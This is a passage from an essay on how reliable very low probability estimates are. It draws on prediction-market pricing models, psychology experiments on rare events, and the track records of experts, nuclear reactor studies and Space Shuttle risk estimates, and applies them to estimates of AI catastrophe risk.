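The replies to Manski concern how much traders stake. *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium* (Gjerstad, 2004) and *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) consider traders who value money by its logarithm, so that losing half their wealth hurts as much as doubling it pleases. Such traders stake an amount proportional to the gap between their belief and the price, rather than betting everything on a small disagreement. The price then settles exactly at the average belief, which would be 5 cents in the example above. If beliefs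 are related to wealth, the average gives richer traders more weight.

*Prediction market prices under risk aversion and heterogeneous beliefs* (2017) proves that the exact match holds only for logarithmic traders. Gjerstad found that when beliefs are spread symmetrically around their average, traders somewhat less cautious than logarithmic ones push prices towards 50%, while more cautious traders push them towards 0% or 100%. Economists measure this caution with a coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic traders. Gjerstad cites typical estimates from 0.5 to 1.5, on both sides of 1, so disagreement alone could make a longshot overpriced or underpriced.

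Wolfers and Zitzewitz regard the gaps between prices and the average belief as small. In simulations with beliefs spread over ten percentage points, prices were usually within one point of the average belief, except when traders were indifferent to risk. But the gaps were widest near $0 and $1, where an error of one point matters most.

Manski's result still holds if traders also learn from the price and move their beliefs part of the way towards it. *Aggregation of Information and Beliefs* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2009) models traders who draw correct inferences from the price. It found that limited stakes still make the price respond too little to news, and that the effect is stronger when traders' initial beliefs differ more. Good news about a feared disaster would then lower the price by less than it should.

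Disagreement among traders does not seem to be enough to explain the losses on cheap Kalshi contracts. Bürgi and colleagues built a model in which traders with stronger opinions become takers and the others become makers. This explains why takers do worse, but to explain why makers also lose money on cheap contracts, they had to add a small tendency to overestimate low probabilities.

### Money tied up until the outcome

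A trader who thinks an event is impossible can buy No and wait for it to pay $1. At 90 cents, No is an excellent trade if it pays tomorrow but a poor one if it pays in five years, because 90 cents in a bank at 5% interest would grow to $1.15 by then. At that rate, a guaranteed $1 in five years is worth 78 cents today, so the trader won't pay more than that for No. The price of Yes on an impossible event can therefore stay near 22 cents, as long as someone is willing to buy it at that price.

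Page and Clemen worked out the general case. Let p be the Yes price in dollars and g the factor by which money would otherwise grow, which is 1.28 for five years at 5%. A trader buys Yes only if their probability is above p · g, and buys No only if it is below 1 − (1 − p) · g. At a Yes price of 30 cents, traders with probabilities between 11% and 38% stay out. That range extends further below the price than above it, so in typical cases more potential sellers than potential buyers drop out, and the price rises towards 50 cents.

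A test of the model on 1,787 Intrade markets, with more than 500,000 trades, found that contracts priced at 20 cents paid out 15.3% of the time, and those on politics only 10.9% of the time. The bias was stronger for prices more than 100 days before the outcome, as the model predicts. Buying above 50 cents and selling below it earned 9.55% on later contracts, but a trader who wanted a return of 25% a year would have found no trades that met that target.

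The model is least accurate at very low prices. In the model, with interest at 5% and a year or more left on the contract, nobody who cared only about profit would trade below 5 cents. People on Intrade did, and prices very close to zero were about right. Page and Clemen suggest that the traders left in that range may enjoy gambling, or may want to use the price to send a message to other people.

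Tied-up money also doesn't explain why longshots are overpriced just before an outcome. At 5% interest, a ten-day wait costs about an eighth of a cent in interest on a $1 contract, yet Bürgi and colleagues found large losses on cheap contracts within ten days of closing. For some events, Polymarket lets sellers use the same collateral for several outcomes, which reduces the cash needed to bet against longshots. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that losses on longshots were no smaller in those events.

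Forecasting sites where nobody has money tied up offer another test. Yang (2026), in *Are Prediction Market Prices Probabilities?*, estimated how far forecasts and prices on six platforms differed from the true chances, using one constant shift for each platform. The shift was upwards on Kalshi and larger on Metaculus, where forecasters compete for reputation. An event with a 5% chance would stand at about 7% on Kalshi and 9% on Metaculus. On Manifold, which uses play money, the shift was downwards, to about 3% for the same event. A constant shift affects likely events as well as unlikely ones, so these figures may reflect a general lean towards Yes or No more than an error specific to extreme probabilities. Even so, lost interest can't explain an overstatement on Metaculus.

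Exchanges can reduce the cost of waiting by paying interest on open positions. Kalshi now pays 3.50% a year on both cash and positions if the account averages at least $250 and the user is in the United States. Polymarket was paying 4.00% in March 2026, but only on 13 political markets, none of them about AI.

Kalshi's interest rate lowers the sceptic's limit in the five-year example from 22 cents to about 8 if money elsewhere still earns 5%, but only from 50 cents to 44 if the sceptic wants 15% a year. Intrade paid interest on balances above $20,000 and its distant contracts were still biased, which suggests that traders who want high returns matter.

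Quantcha's *How the Seahawks Exposed Polymarket's Long-Term Problem* compares the price of one long-dated contract on Kalshi and Polymarket. The Seattle Seahawks' chance of winning the next Super Bowl was priced at 8.5% on Kalshi and 10.5% on Polymarket, which paid no interest on the contract. If 8.5% was right, a Polymarket trader who bet against the team would expect to earn about 2.2% over nine months, less than a safe investment would pay. This fits the model, but it is only one contract. Le's slopes show the opposite pattern for politics more than a month ahead, with much stronger compression on Kalshi than on Polymarket.

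Long deadlines make the problem extreme for AI. At 5% interest, $1 in 2100 is worth less than 3 cents today, so a sceptic who bet real money and had to wait until 2100 for the payout would not sell a Yes contract on extinction before then for less than 97 cents. Yet Manifold's contract stood at 14%. Its sceptics evidently weren't comparing their stakes with a bank deposit, since they were betting mana, which is play money, and they could hope to sell their positions long before 2100.

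### Bets that no winner could collect

Extinction adds a problem that pushes prices in the opposite direction. A Yes contract pays only when its owner is dead, so holding it to the end is worth nothing to someone who cares only about spending the winnings, whether the chance of extinction is 0.01% or 50%. If everyone reasoned this way, the price would be zero. People who do buy might hope to resell at a higher price or want to register an opinion, but neither motive ties the price closely to the probability.

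A sceptic can bet against human extinction by paying first, so that the person who fears it can spend the money beforehand. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who expects advanced systems to cause human extinction. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030.

The bet is in effect a loan, so the probability it implies depends on the interest rate. If Caplan were repaid, he would earn about 5.5% a year above inflation. Someone on Yudkowsky's side who could otherwise borrow at 2% above inflation would break even if the chance of extinction by 2030 were 35%. If they could otherwise borrow at 5% above inflation, the break-even chance would be about 6%.

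Such a bet is almost useless for measuring small probabilities. Interest aside, someone who puts extinction at 1% should be willing to repay $101.01 on a loan of $100, and someone who puts it at 0.01% should be willing to repay $100.01. The risk that the borrower goes bankrupt, dies or refuses to pay can easily obscure this one-dollar difference.

### Interest rates as evidence

In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, were too low for investors to be expecting AI to end the world or make them rich soon. People who expect either outcome have little reason to save, so they would save less and borrow more, which would raise real rates.

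In the standard economic model behind this argument, an annual chance of extinction raises the real interest rate by roughly the same amount. A 1% risk adds about one percentage point, while a 0.01% risk adds a hundredth of a point, too little to separate from the effects of government borrowing, ageing populations and central bank policy. Low rates are therefore some evidence against a widespread belief in a large, near-term risk, but nobody could use them to tell whether investors put the annual risk at 0.01% or at zero.

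Even for larger risks, the inference holds only if investors have thought about AI and acted on their conclusions. A few people who expect extinction can't move the world's bond markets by saving less. They could bet on higher rates, but they would profit only if other investors came to agree with them while there was still time to spend the gains. A rise in rates would also be ambiguous, because it could reflect fear of extinction, hopes of rapid growth, or heavy borrowing to build data centres. And some people might respond to AI by saving more, because they expect to lose their jobs.

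### Which models apply to AI estimates

Only the first two models in the table could explain a distortion in an expert's estimate. The others describe effects of trading, so a correction based on them applies only to contract prices.

| Model | Predicted error near zero | Could it affect an expert's AI estimate? | Could it affect an AI contract's price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Group averages too high; a single very low estimate probably too low | Yes | Yes, mainly with few traders |
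| Probability weighting | Too high | Yes, if it distorts beliefs as well as choices | Yes |
| Love of risk | Too high | No | Yes, but racetrack evidence counts against it |
| Disagreement among less cautious traders | Usually too high | No | Yes |
| Disagreement among very cautious traders | Usually too low | No | Yes |
| Tied-up money | Too high, especially with distant deadlines | No | Yes, if the contract runs for years |
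| No payout after extinction | Too low | No | Yes, for extinction only |

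## Experiments on how people judge rare events

In an experiment, researchers can ask people for a probability and compare it with the true value, which they can't do at a racetrack. But many experiments on rare events record only choices between gambles, and these choices are as ambiguous as bets on horses.

### Estimates of deaths

The best-known study of stated estimates is *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978). In one experiment, 74 people who answered an advertisement in a student newspaper estimated how many Americans die per year from each of 40 causes. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told one group that motor vehicle accidents kill 50,000 people a year and the other that electrocution kills 1,000. The table lists some of the average answers as geometric means, which limit the influence of a few huge estimates.

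| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Average estimate, group told 50,000 | Average estimate, group told 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 64 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

Both groups overestimated most of the rare causes and underestimated the common ones. Heart disease killed over 350,000 times as many people as botulism, but the average estimates differed by a factor of only 68 in the first group and 244 in the second.

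Every cause on the list had a small probability, and both groups overestimated some and underestimated others, so this result doesn't show that we overestimate small probabilities in general, although people often cite it as evidence that we do. Even heart disease killed only about 0.36% of the population each year, and both groups' estimates for it were about thirty times too low. The first group tended to overestimate causes that killed fewer than about 800 people a year, or one person in 260,000, and to underestimate those that killed more. For the second group, the dividing line was about 250 deaths. The answers were too close to the middle of the list, rather than too close to 50%. If estimates of AI risk are biased in the same way, a figure of 0.1% could be too high or too low, depending on which other risks the person has in mind.

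Publicity also affected people's estimates. Tornadoes and lightning killed similar numbers of people, but the average estimates for tornadoes were five to seven times higher. Lichtenstein and colleagues counted the deaths reported in a local newspaper on 184 days and found 36 from tornadoes, one from lightning and none from diabetes. Causes with more reported deaths tended to get higher estimates than their true frequency would predict.

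Being well informed helped only a little. In another experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, compared 106 pairs of causes of death, judging which was more likely and by how many times. The League members picked the right cause 77% of the time and the students 71%, but the League members' ratios were not significantly more accurate. Strokes killed almost twice as many people as all accidents combined, yet fewer than a quarter of either group knew that strokes killed more.

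Warning people about bias didn't help either. The researchers gave 29 students the average answers to 19 badly misjudged pairs, explained how publicity and memorable cases distort such estimates, and asked for better answers. On an average pair, 53.8% of them improved on the earlier answer, compared with 52.4% of a group that got no explanation.

### Bias or regression?

Psychologists have since argued over how much of this pattern is statistical regression. Someone with only a vague idea of how many people die of botulism might sensibly move their estimate towards the toll of a typical cause of death. That would make estimates too high for rare causes and too low for common ones, even if the person had no particular tendency to exaggerate rare dangers.

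Simple random error is not enough to explain the results. If it were, sorting the causes by people's estimates instead of by actual deaths should remove or reverse the pattern, but the pattern remained. The first group's average estimate was below 300 for seven causes, and all seven killed fewer people than the group thought. Its average was above 9,000 for six causes (excluding motor vehicle accidents, whose toll the group already knew), and all six killed more people than it thought. Careless answers are not the main reason either, since medians gave essentially the same results as geometric means.

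Deliberate caution remains a plausible explanation. When Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people to compare how often common words appear in English, they didn't tend to underestimate large ratios. People see far more words than deaths, so they have less reason to move their estimates for words towards a typical value. The result also means that a reluctance to write down large numbers can't explain the errors about deaths.

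Later experiments found similar errors in stated probabilities. In *Expectation formation in an evolving game of uncertainty* (Foster, Frijters and colleagues, 2018), people bet on one of five cars in a computer race. Before the race and at three points during it, they said how many times out of 1,000 their car would win from that point. The researchers simulated the rest of the race many times to find the true chance. Participants overstated low chances and understated high ones, and their answers improved only slightly over six races.

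In *High Chances and Close Margins*, Urminsky, Shen and Nero (2018) gave some of their 197 participants a forecast of how many more red marbles than green a jar of 99 held. They asked these participants for the chance that most of the marbles were red, and paid them for accuracy. When the expected margin was 36 marbles, the correct answer was 96%, but the average answer was significantly lower. Participants therefore overstated the 4% chance that red was not the majority, even though they had a good forecast of the margin.

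### Learning the odds from a description or from samples

When people learn the odds by experience, their choices can imply the opposite error. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students in Israel choices between gambles that paid in points worth two cents each. Half read a description of the odds. The others saw two buttons, each of which produced a random outcome from one of the gambles, and could press them as often as they liked before making one choice that counted. The table covers three of the six problems, with about 25 people in each group per problem.

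| Gamble with the rare outcome | Alternative | Chose the gamble after reading the odds | Chose the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning 32 points | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 points | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 points | Lose 3 for certain | 36% | 72% |

The last row most resembles a decision about a disaster. People who learned from samples were twice as likely to risk the large loss.

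The main reason is that many of them had seen few large losses or none. The typical participant pressed the buttons 15 times per problem, or about seven times for each gamble. An outcome with a 10% probability has a 48% chance of never appearing in seven draws. All twelve people who saw the 32-point loss less often than its probability would predict took the gamble, compared with six of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected.

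Small samples of a rare event give the correct rate on average but mislead most people who see them. Suppose an AI system deletes a user's files in 0.1% of tasks, and 1,000 users each watch it do 100 tasks. The rates they observe will average about 0.1%, but about 905 users will see no deletions, and nearly all the others will see one, which suggests a rate of 1%.

Researchers disagree about how much of the gap is due to samples like these. In *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Barron and Ursino (2013) describe Craig Fox and Liat Hadar's view that sampling error explains it, but argue that people underweight rare events even beyond that error. One possible reason is that people give more weight to recent outcomes. In Hertwig and colleagues' experiment, the second half of a person's draws predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. A rare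 event is unlikely to have happened recently, so it would have little influence even on someone who had seen it.

No one has observed human extinction, so a person who relies on experience will tend to dismiss the risk, whatever its true size. People who work on AI risk also read detailed descriptions of how extinction could happen, but these descriptions, unlike those in the experiment, don't come with known odds.

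### Splitting a risk into parts

The way a question divides up the possibilities can also change the answer. In a 1978 study (reprinted in 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein used a fault tree, a diagram of the ways something can go wrong, for a car that won't start. They asked experienced mechanics to divide 100 such cases among seven branches, including the battery, the fuel system and "all other problems". Other mechanics saw a tree with three of the branches missing. The cases from those branches belonged under "all other problems", but the mechanics increased that category by only about half as much as they should have. Students did worse. Splitting a branch in two also made it seem more important.

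People may not think of causes that aren't listed. They may also assume, often reasonably, that whoever drew the fault tree included all the important ones. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested both explanations and a third, that people are unsure what each category covers.

The fault-tree study fixed the total number of cases at 100, so it showed only that the shares changed. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) concerns the probability of the whole event. They argued that people judge descriptions of events, and that a more detailed description usually makes the same event seem more likely. In one of their experiments, some people put the chance that a death was from natural causes at 58%. Others gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73%. Listing more of the alternatives to an event makes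 it seem less likely.

A higher total can be more accurate, because splitting up a risk can remind people of real dangers they had overlooked. In Lichtenstein and colleagues' figures, disease caused about 92% of deaths, so in that example the detailed question gave the better answer.

It can also raise the total because people tend to start by giving each listed category an equal share, a habit unrelated to evidence. In the five studies in Fox and Clemen's *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), this bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis also showed it. The Journalist's Resource describes a 2013 study by Colin Camerer, Fox and colleagues that found that grouping outcomes differently also affects prediction-market prices.

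*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models the stated probability as a weighted average of a person's own belief and a starting assumption about the categories. If the starting assumption is equal shares, and k of the n categories count as the event, the formula is:

stated probability = (1 − w) · belief + w · k/n

Here w is the weight on equal shares. Suppose a survey asks about an AI catastrophe that kills at least ten million people before 2050. One version has a single category for it. Another splits it into an engineered epidemic, an attack on power and water supplies, a war involving autonomous weapons, and any other AI catastrophe. A third keeps one category for AI catastrophe but describes four futures without such a catastrophe. The table gives the total for AI catastrophe if w is 10%.

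| Categories shown | Equal share for AI catastrophe | Total if the belief is 2% | Total if the belief is 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, no AI catastrophe | 50% | 6.8% | 5.0% |
| Four kinds of AI catastrophe, no AI catastrophe | 80% | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| AI catastrophe, four futures without one | 20% | 3.8% | 2.0% |

The wording changes the answer more than a hundredfold difference in belief does. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each of the four catastrophes would inflate the total even more. If the person thinks each has a 0.5% chance, the formula gives 5.45% for each and 21.8% in total, about eleven times the 2% they believe.

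The 10% weight is only for illustration. It would rule out any answer below 5% on a yes-or-no question, and many people give lower answers. With a weight of 1% and a belief of 0.02%, the answers to the first two versions would be 0.5% and 0.8%. The bias would be much smaller in percentage points, but the answers would still be at least 25 times the belief.

### Telling tiny probabilities apart

Few experiments use probabilities near 1 in 10,000. In *Human decision making in black swan situations*, Perfors and Van Dam (2018) gave 519 people online between 3,000 and 7,000 points and asked them to choose between two gambles. In one condition, the riskier gamble had about a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing all their points, and the other had no such risk. The reported statistics imply that about 56% chose the gamble without that risk. In the other condition, both gambles could wipe out their points.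 The chance was 1 in 10,000 for the safer gamble and 15 in 10,000 for the riskier one. About 69% chose the riskier gamble, which offered larger gains.

So people seemed to care whether they could lose everything, but not much about how likely that was. The number of points they stood to lose made no clear difference either. In a second experiment, with 485 people and chances of loss ten times as high, the safer gamble was better on average at every starting total. A small majority still chose the riskier gamble when both gambles could wipe out their points.

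The stakes were too small for the experiment to prove that people can't tell such probabilities apart. Someone with 5,000 points could lose 50 cents, so the extra risk cost them an average of 0.07 cents, which was reasonable to ignore.

The participants' choice of a strategy for 2,000 plays provides better evidence. In the first experiment, the safer gamble had about an 18% chance of wiping out a player's points at least once in those plays, and the riskier one had about a 95% chance. The riskier gamble would also have left them about 3,000 points (30 cents) worse off on average. Even so, when both gambles carried the risk, slightly more of those who stuck to one gamble chose the riskier one. In the second experiment they had no clear preference, which suggests that they paid some attention to the difference.

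These experiments asked people to make choices, and people may do better when they have to write down a number. The participants who estimated deaths gave different figures for rare and common causes, although the range was far too narrow. The answer format also matters, since people give much lower estimates of the probability of extinction from AI when they answer as "1 in X" than as a percentage.

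### Applying the results to AI experts

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public, with little or no money at stake. The few tests on experts suggest that expertise reduces some errors but doesn't remove them. The mechanics did better than the students, and Fox and Clemen found less bias among people with more knowledge. Foster and colleagues also cite a 1948 experiment in which professors of mathematics, statistics and psychology overweighted low probabilities, although this showed in their bets, not in their stated beliefs.

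The experiments also needed a correct answer, such as a death toll or the odds of a gamble. AI catastrophe has no known correct probability, and an expert's estimate depends on arguments about systems that may not exist yet. Foster and colleagues found that people who were less sure of their own estimates responded less to real changes in the odds. If AI experts do the same, their estimates may change too little when the risk rises or falls. The finding may not carry over, though, because the possible outcomes of a car race are known, and an AI expert may have left out the most important outcome.

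## Track records of experts who gave very low or very high probabilities

Most participants in laboratory studies have no special knowledge of the events they judge. But some specialists have made enough forecasts in their own fields that we can check how often the events they called nearly impossible or nearly certain happened.

### Political experts

*Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, reports one of the longest records, covering almost 20 years of forecasts. According to a library catalogue's review of his later book *Superforecasting*, there were 82,361 predictions from 284 experts in fields such as political science, economics and journalism. About 15% of the events they gave little or no chance happened, and more than a quarter of those they called certain did not happen.

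*Expert Political judgment*, a set of notes on the 2005 book, reports how experts did on ordinary political questions. They rated the likelihood of three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, for example whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. One of the three had to happen, so the average outcome happened a third of the time. Outcomes that experts ruled out with a 0 happened 15% of the time, so the experts knew something, but much less than they thought. Rounding can't explain the gap, because an expert rounding to the nearest whole number would write 0 only for probabilities of 5% or less.

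How often "impossible" outcomes happen depends a lot on the questions, so an AI catastrophe doesn't have a 15% chance just because an expert calls it impossible. Going from a third to 15% cuts the odds to about 35% of their starting value. The same cut would take a 1% chance to about 0.35%. The analogy is rough, because the outcomes that experts ruled out may have been less common than the others to begin with.

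Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) complain in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts had done. They also scored some forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The researchers chose subjects in which 5% to 25% of cases change over 25 years, so these results don't show how well anyone can judge a one-in-a-thousand chance.

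Tetlock and colleagues describe a well-replicated tendency to underestimate how fast risk adds up over long periods. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year and the years are independent, the chance over a century is 63.4%. Someone who thinks of a country or a technology as "fairly safe" may give much the same probability for five years as for 25. But Tetlock and colleagues also note that specialists have career reasons to exaggerate the dangers they study.

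### Forecasting tournaments

Tetlock's experts had little practice with probabilities and got little feedback. The Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, gave its volunteers scores after each question closed and trained some of them for an hour. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analysed 494,552 of the volunteers' forecasts on 344 questions. They compared the probabilities that forecasters gave to the outcomes they thought most likely with how often those outcomes happened.

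On average, forecasters were 65.4% sure and were right 63.3% of the time. The errors were larger at the top of the scale:

| Stated probability of the likeliest outcome | How often it happened | Implied chance of any other outcome | How often another outcome happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 5% | 10% |
| 100% | 84% | 0% | 16% |

The figure in the bottom row is close to Tetlock's 15%, even though these forecasters were much better calibrated overall. The row covers 7.8% of the forecasts, or about 38,600, but there were more than 1,400 forecasts per question, so one surprising result could make hundreds of confident forecasts wrong at once. Many of the worst forecasts were made soon after a question opened, which Moore and colleagues compare to "swinging for the fences".

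The agency also picked hard questions and considered events with a chance below 10% or above 90% too easy. A forecaster who said 0% was therefore usually ruling out something the agency thought had at least a 10% chance. The same forecaster might do better on events that everyone considers very unlikely.

These figures cover all the project's forecasters, not just the superforecasters, who were its most accurate. Moore and colleagues compare the whole group's calibration with that of weather forecasters, who are famous for being well calibrated. In a 1977 study, meteorologists predicting the next day's rain had an average Brier score of 0.13. The project's forecasters scored 0.14 in the last week of a question and 0.10 on its last day. These scores average easy and hard forecasts together, so they don't show how accurate either group was when it gave probabilities near zero.

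### Experts' ranges

Experts often estimate a quantity rather than the probability of a yes-or-no event. In structured expert judgement, a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, each expert gives three values: a low one that the true figure has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle one, and a high one that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. The low and high values are both statements about small probabilities. If the expert is calibrated, the true figure falls outside the range between them 10% of the time.

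In a reliability assessment for the Australian Department of Defence, the average expert's 90% ranges contained the true value only 36% of the time. The true value fell outside the ranges more than six times as often as the experts implied.

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) examined 530 experts in 49 studies, using questions from the experts' own fields whose answers the researchers knew or later learned. About three-quarters of the experts failed a calibration test that a perfectly calibrated expert would fail 5% of the time. The studies had about 12 such questions each, and a calibrated expert has less than a 3% chance of giving ranges that miss four or more of 12 answers. An expert can also fail the test by setting middle values that are nearly all too high or too low, so some of the three-quarters may have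 failed for that reason rather than because their ranges were too narrow.

Cooke has also measured how far the middle values were from the truth. In *Wisdom or Madness* (2025), he divided the size of each error by the true value, for 10,189 forecasts by 698 experts. The average of these ratios kept jumping instead of settling as more forecasts were added, because every so often a new error was large enough to outweigh all the earlier ones. Averaging each panel's forecasts first didn't help much. Across 40 panels, the mean error of those averages was about 23,000 times the true value. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (2026), Cooke concludes from such data that adding experts can make an average of point forecasts worse.

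Part of this comes from measuring error as a percentage of the true value. A nonnegative forecast that is too low can miss by at most 100%, while one that is too high can miss by any multiple. When one true value was close to zero, the panel's forecast was off by eight orders of magnitude. Cooke removed true values below 0.1, but the averages still didn't stabilize.

Because probabilities can't exceed 100%, an average of many people's probabilities settles as more people answer, if they answer independently. A few careless answers can still leave the average far above a small true value. The warning applies more directly to averages of unbounded quantities, such as how many people an AI-assisted epidemic would kill.

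### Nuclear reactors

Engineers who estimate the risk of a rare accident usually can't wait for enough accidents to check the figure, so they work out how each part might fail and combine the probabilities. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) did this for American water-cooled reactors and put the chance of a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. By then, commercial reactors of this type had run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt, far too few to test the estimate.

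*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five accidents with core damage in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years worldwide. They happened at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and the total depends on whether the three reactors damaged at Fukushima count as one accident or three. At a rate of one in 20,000 reactor-years, about 0.75 accidents would be expected in 15,000 reactor-years. If accidents are independent, the chance of three or more is about 4%, and the chance of five or more is about 0.1%. But a single tsunami led to the damage in all three Fukushima reactors, so counting them as separate accidents makes the evidence against that rate look stronger than it is.

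Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years, more than five times the 1975 figure. They found little or no sign that the industry had learned from past accidents. Raju (2016), in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents*, concluded that the historical record is enough to reject the industry's estimates with very high confidence. According to *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), statistical studies have "almost universally" found that the industry's method greatly understates the risk.

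The case against the 1975 estimate is weaker than the case against the industry as a whole. The study didn't cover Chernobyl's Soviet design, and Fukushima is in Japan. Three Mile Island, in 1979, is the only core melt at an American commercial water-cooled reactor. If about 100 such reactors ran for 45 years, a yearly risk of one in 20,000 per reactor implies a 20% chance of at least one melt, so a single melt is not very surprising. The study also gave its accident frequencies an uncertainty of a factor of five either way. If that margin applied to core melts, the upper limit was one in 4,000, close to Rose and Sweeting's rate.

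Some engineers thought the study's estimate was too high. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper named after the study's report number, compared the estimate with the record of commercial and US Navy reactors and concluded that it "cannot be an underestimation". A published reply disputed this but accepted that no water-cooled reactor had yet suffered a core melt. Inspections later showed that much of the core at Three Mile Island had melted, and with so few accidents, one mistake in the count can change the conclusion.

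### The Space Shuttle

After the Space Shuttle Challenger was lost in January 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry's report. He reported that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at about one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about one in 100.

For the main engines alone, engineers at a NASA centre estimated a one in 300 chance of failure, while those at the manufacturer estimated one in 10,000. A range safety officer simply counted past failures of solid-fuel rockets and found 121 in nearly 2,900 flights, or about one in 25. Feynman thought one in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that great care might bring the rate a little below one in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets carried no crew, and that with a crew "the probability of mission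 success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

Managers also treated earlier successes as evidence of safety, even though hot gas had damaged the rocket seals on some of those flights. Before Challenger's last flight, the Shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. If the risk was one in 100 per flight, there was a 79% chance of such a record, so it was almost no help in judging which estimate was right.

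NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 missions, a rate of about 1.5%, as Big Think notes. The table compares the Shuttle and reactor records with the estimates. The last two columns are simple calculations that assume independent events and a constant risk.

| Estimate | Events | Rates consistent with the record (95% interval) | Chance of at least this many events if the estimate was right |
|---|---|---|---|
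| Reactors worldwide, 1 in 20,000 | 3 in 15,000 reactor-years | 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,700 | 4% |
| American reactors, 1 in 20,000 | 1 in about 4,500 reactor-years | 1 in 180,000 to 1 in 800 | 20% |
| Shuttle managers, 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 135 flights | 1 in 560 to 1 in 19 | About 1 in a million |
| Shuttle engineers, 1 in 100 | 2 in 135 flights | 1 in 560 to 1 in 19 | 39% |

The managers' estimate was wrong by a factor of more than a hundred, even at the end of the interval most favourable to them. The engineers' figure fits the record, but so would one in 50 or one in 300. Hindsight may also have influenced the engineers' figure, since Feynman collected many of the estimates after the accident.

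The engineers may also have been too optimistic about the early flights. A later NASA analysis, covered in a news report reproduced by collectSPACE, put the risk of losing the shuttle at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, including Challenger's last. *Shuttle Risk Progression* describes the method, which applies NASA's final risk model and 30 years of flight experience to earlier flights. The estimates depend on that model, and they imply 2.6 expected losses in the first 25 flights. Only one shuttle was lost in those flights, but luck could easily explain the difference.

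### Which low estimates get checked

The reactor and Shuttle estimates are famous because accidents followed. If engineers correctly give a one-in-1,000 lifetime risk of disaster to each of 1,000 projects, there is a 63% chance of at least one disaster. Investigators will then look up the estimate for the project that failed, and it will look absurd, but few people will check the estimates for the other projects.

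*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes how even calibrated forecasts seem to have been too low when people judge them only after extreme events. Forecasters who expect this have a reason to exaggerate, because nobody will check their warnings if nothing happens. The remedy is to group forecasts by their stated probability, as in a reliability diagram. Tetlock and the Good Judgment Project collected their forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes, so this problem affects their results much less.

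Selection could explain some of the reactor result. Someone who looked through 25 technologies, each with a correct risk estimate, would expect to find about one with a record as bad as three core melts in 15,000 reactor-years. Selection can't explain the Shuttle record. If the managers' estimate had been correct, someone would have to look through about a million Shuttle programmes to expect to find one with two losses in 135 flights.

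Events that could happen at any time before a deadline cause another distortion, even when a researcher includes every forecast with a known outcome. If 1,000 calibrated forecasts each give a 10% chance of an earthquake within 30 years, about 35 will have come true after ten years. The other 965 are still open, so a dataset of settled forecasts contains 35 earthquakes and no failures. If the dataset also includes 1,000 calibrated 10% forecasts whose deadlines have passed, 100 of which came true, 10% forecasts will appear to come true 13% of the time.

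Niklas Lehmann's *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* measured this bias on Metaculus and also gives an example from earthquake forecasting. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published 30-year earthquake forecasts for California. In 2019 earthquakes of up to magnitude 7.1 struck Ridgecrest, in an area where the forecast gave less than a 10% chance of one above 6.7. Nobody can score the full set of forecasts until 2038, so it is too early to call this a bad miss. Lehmann also simulated a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each of 100,000 events. Even these forecasts looked too low at every check until the last deadline had passed.

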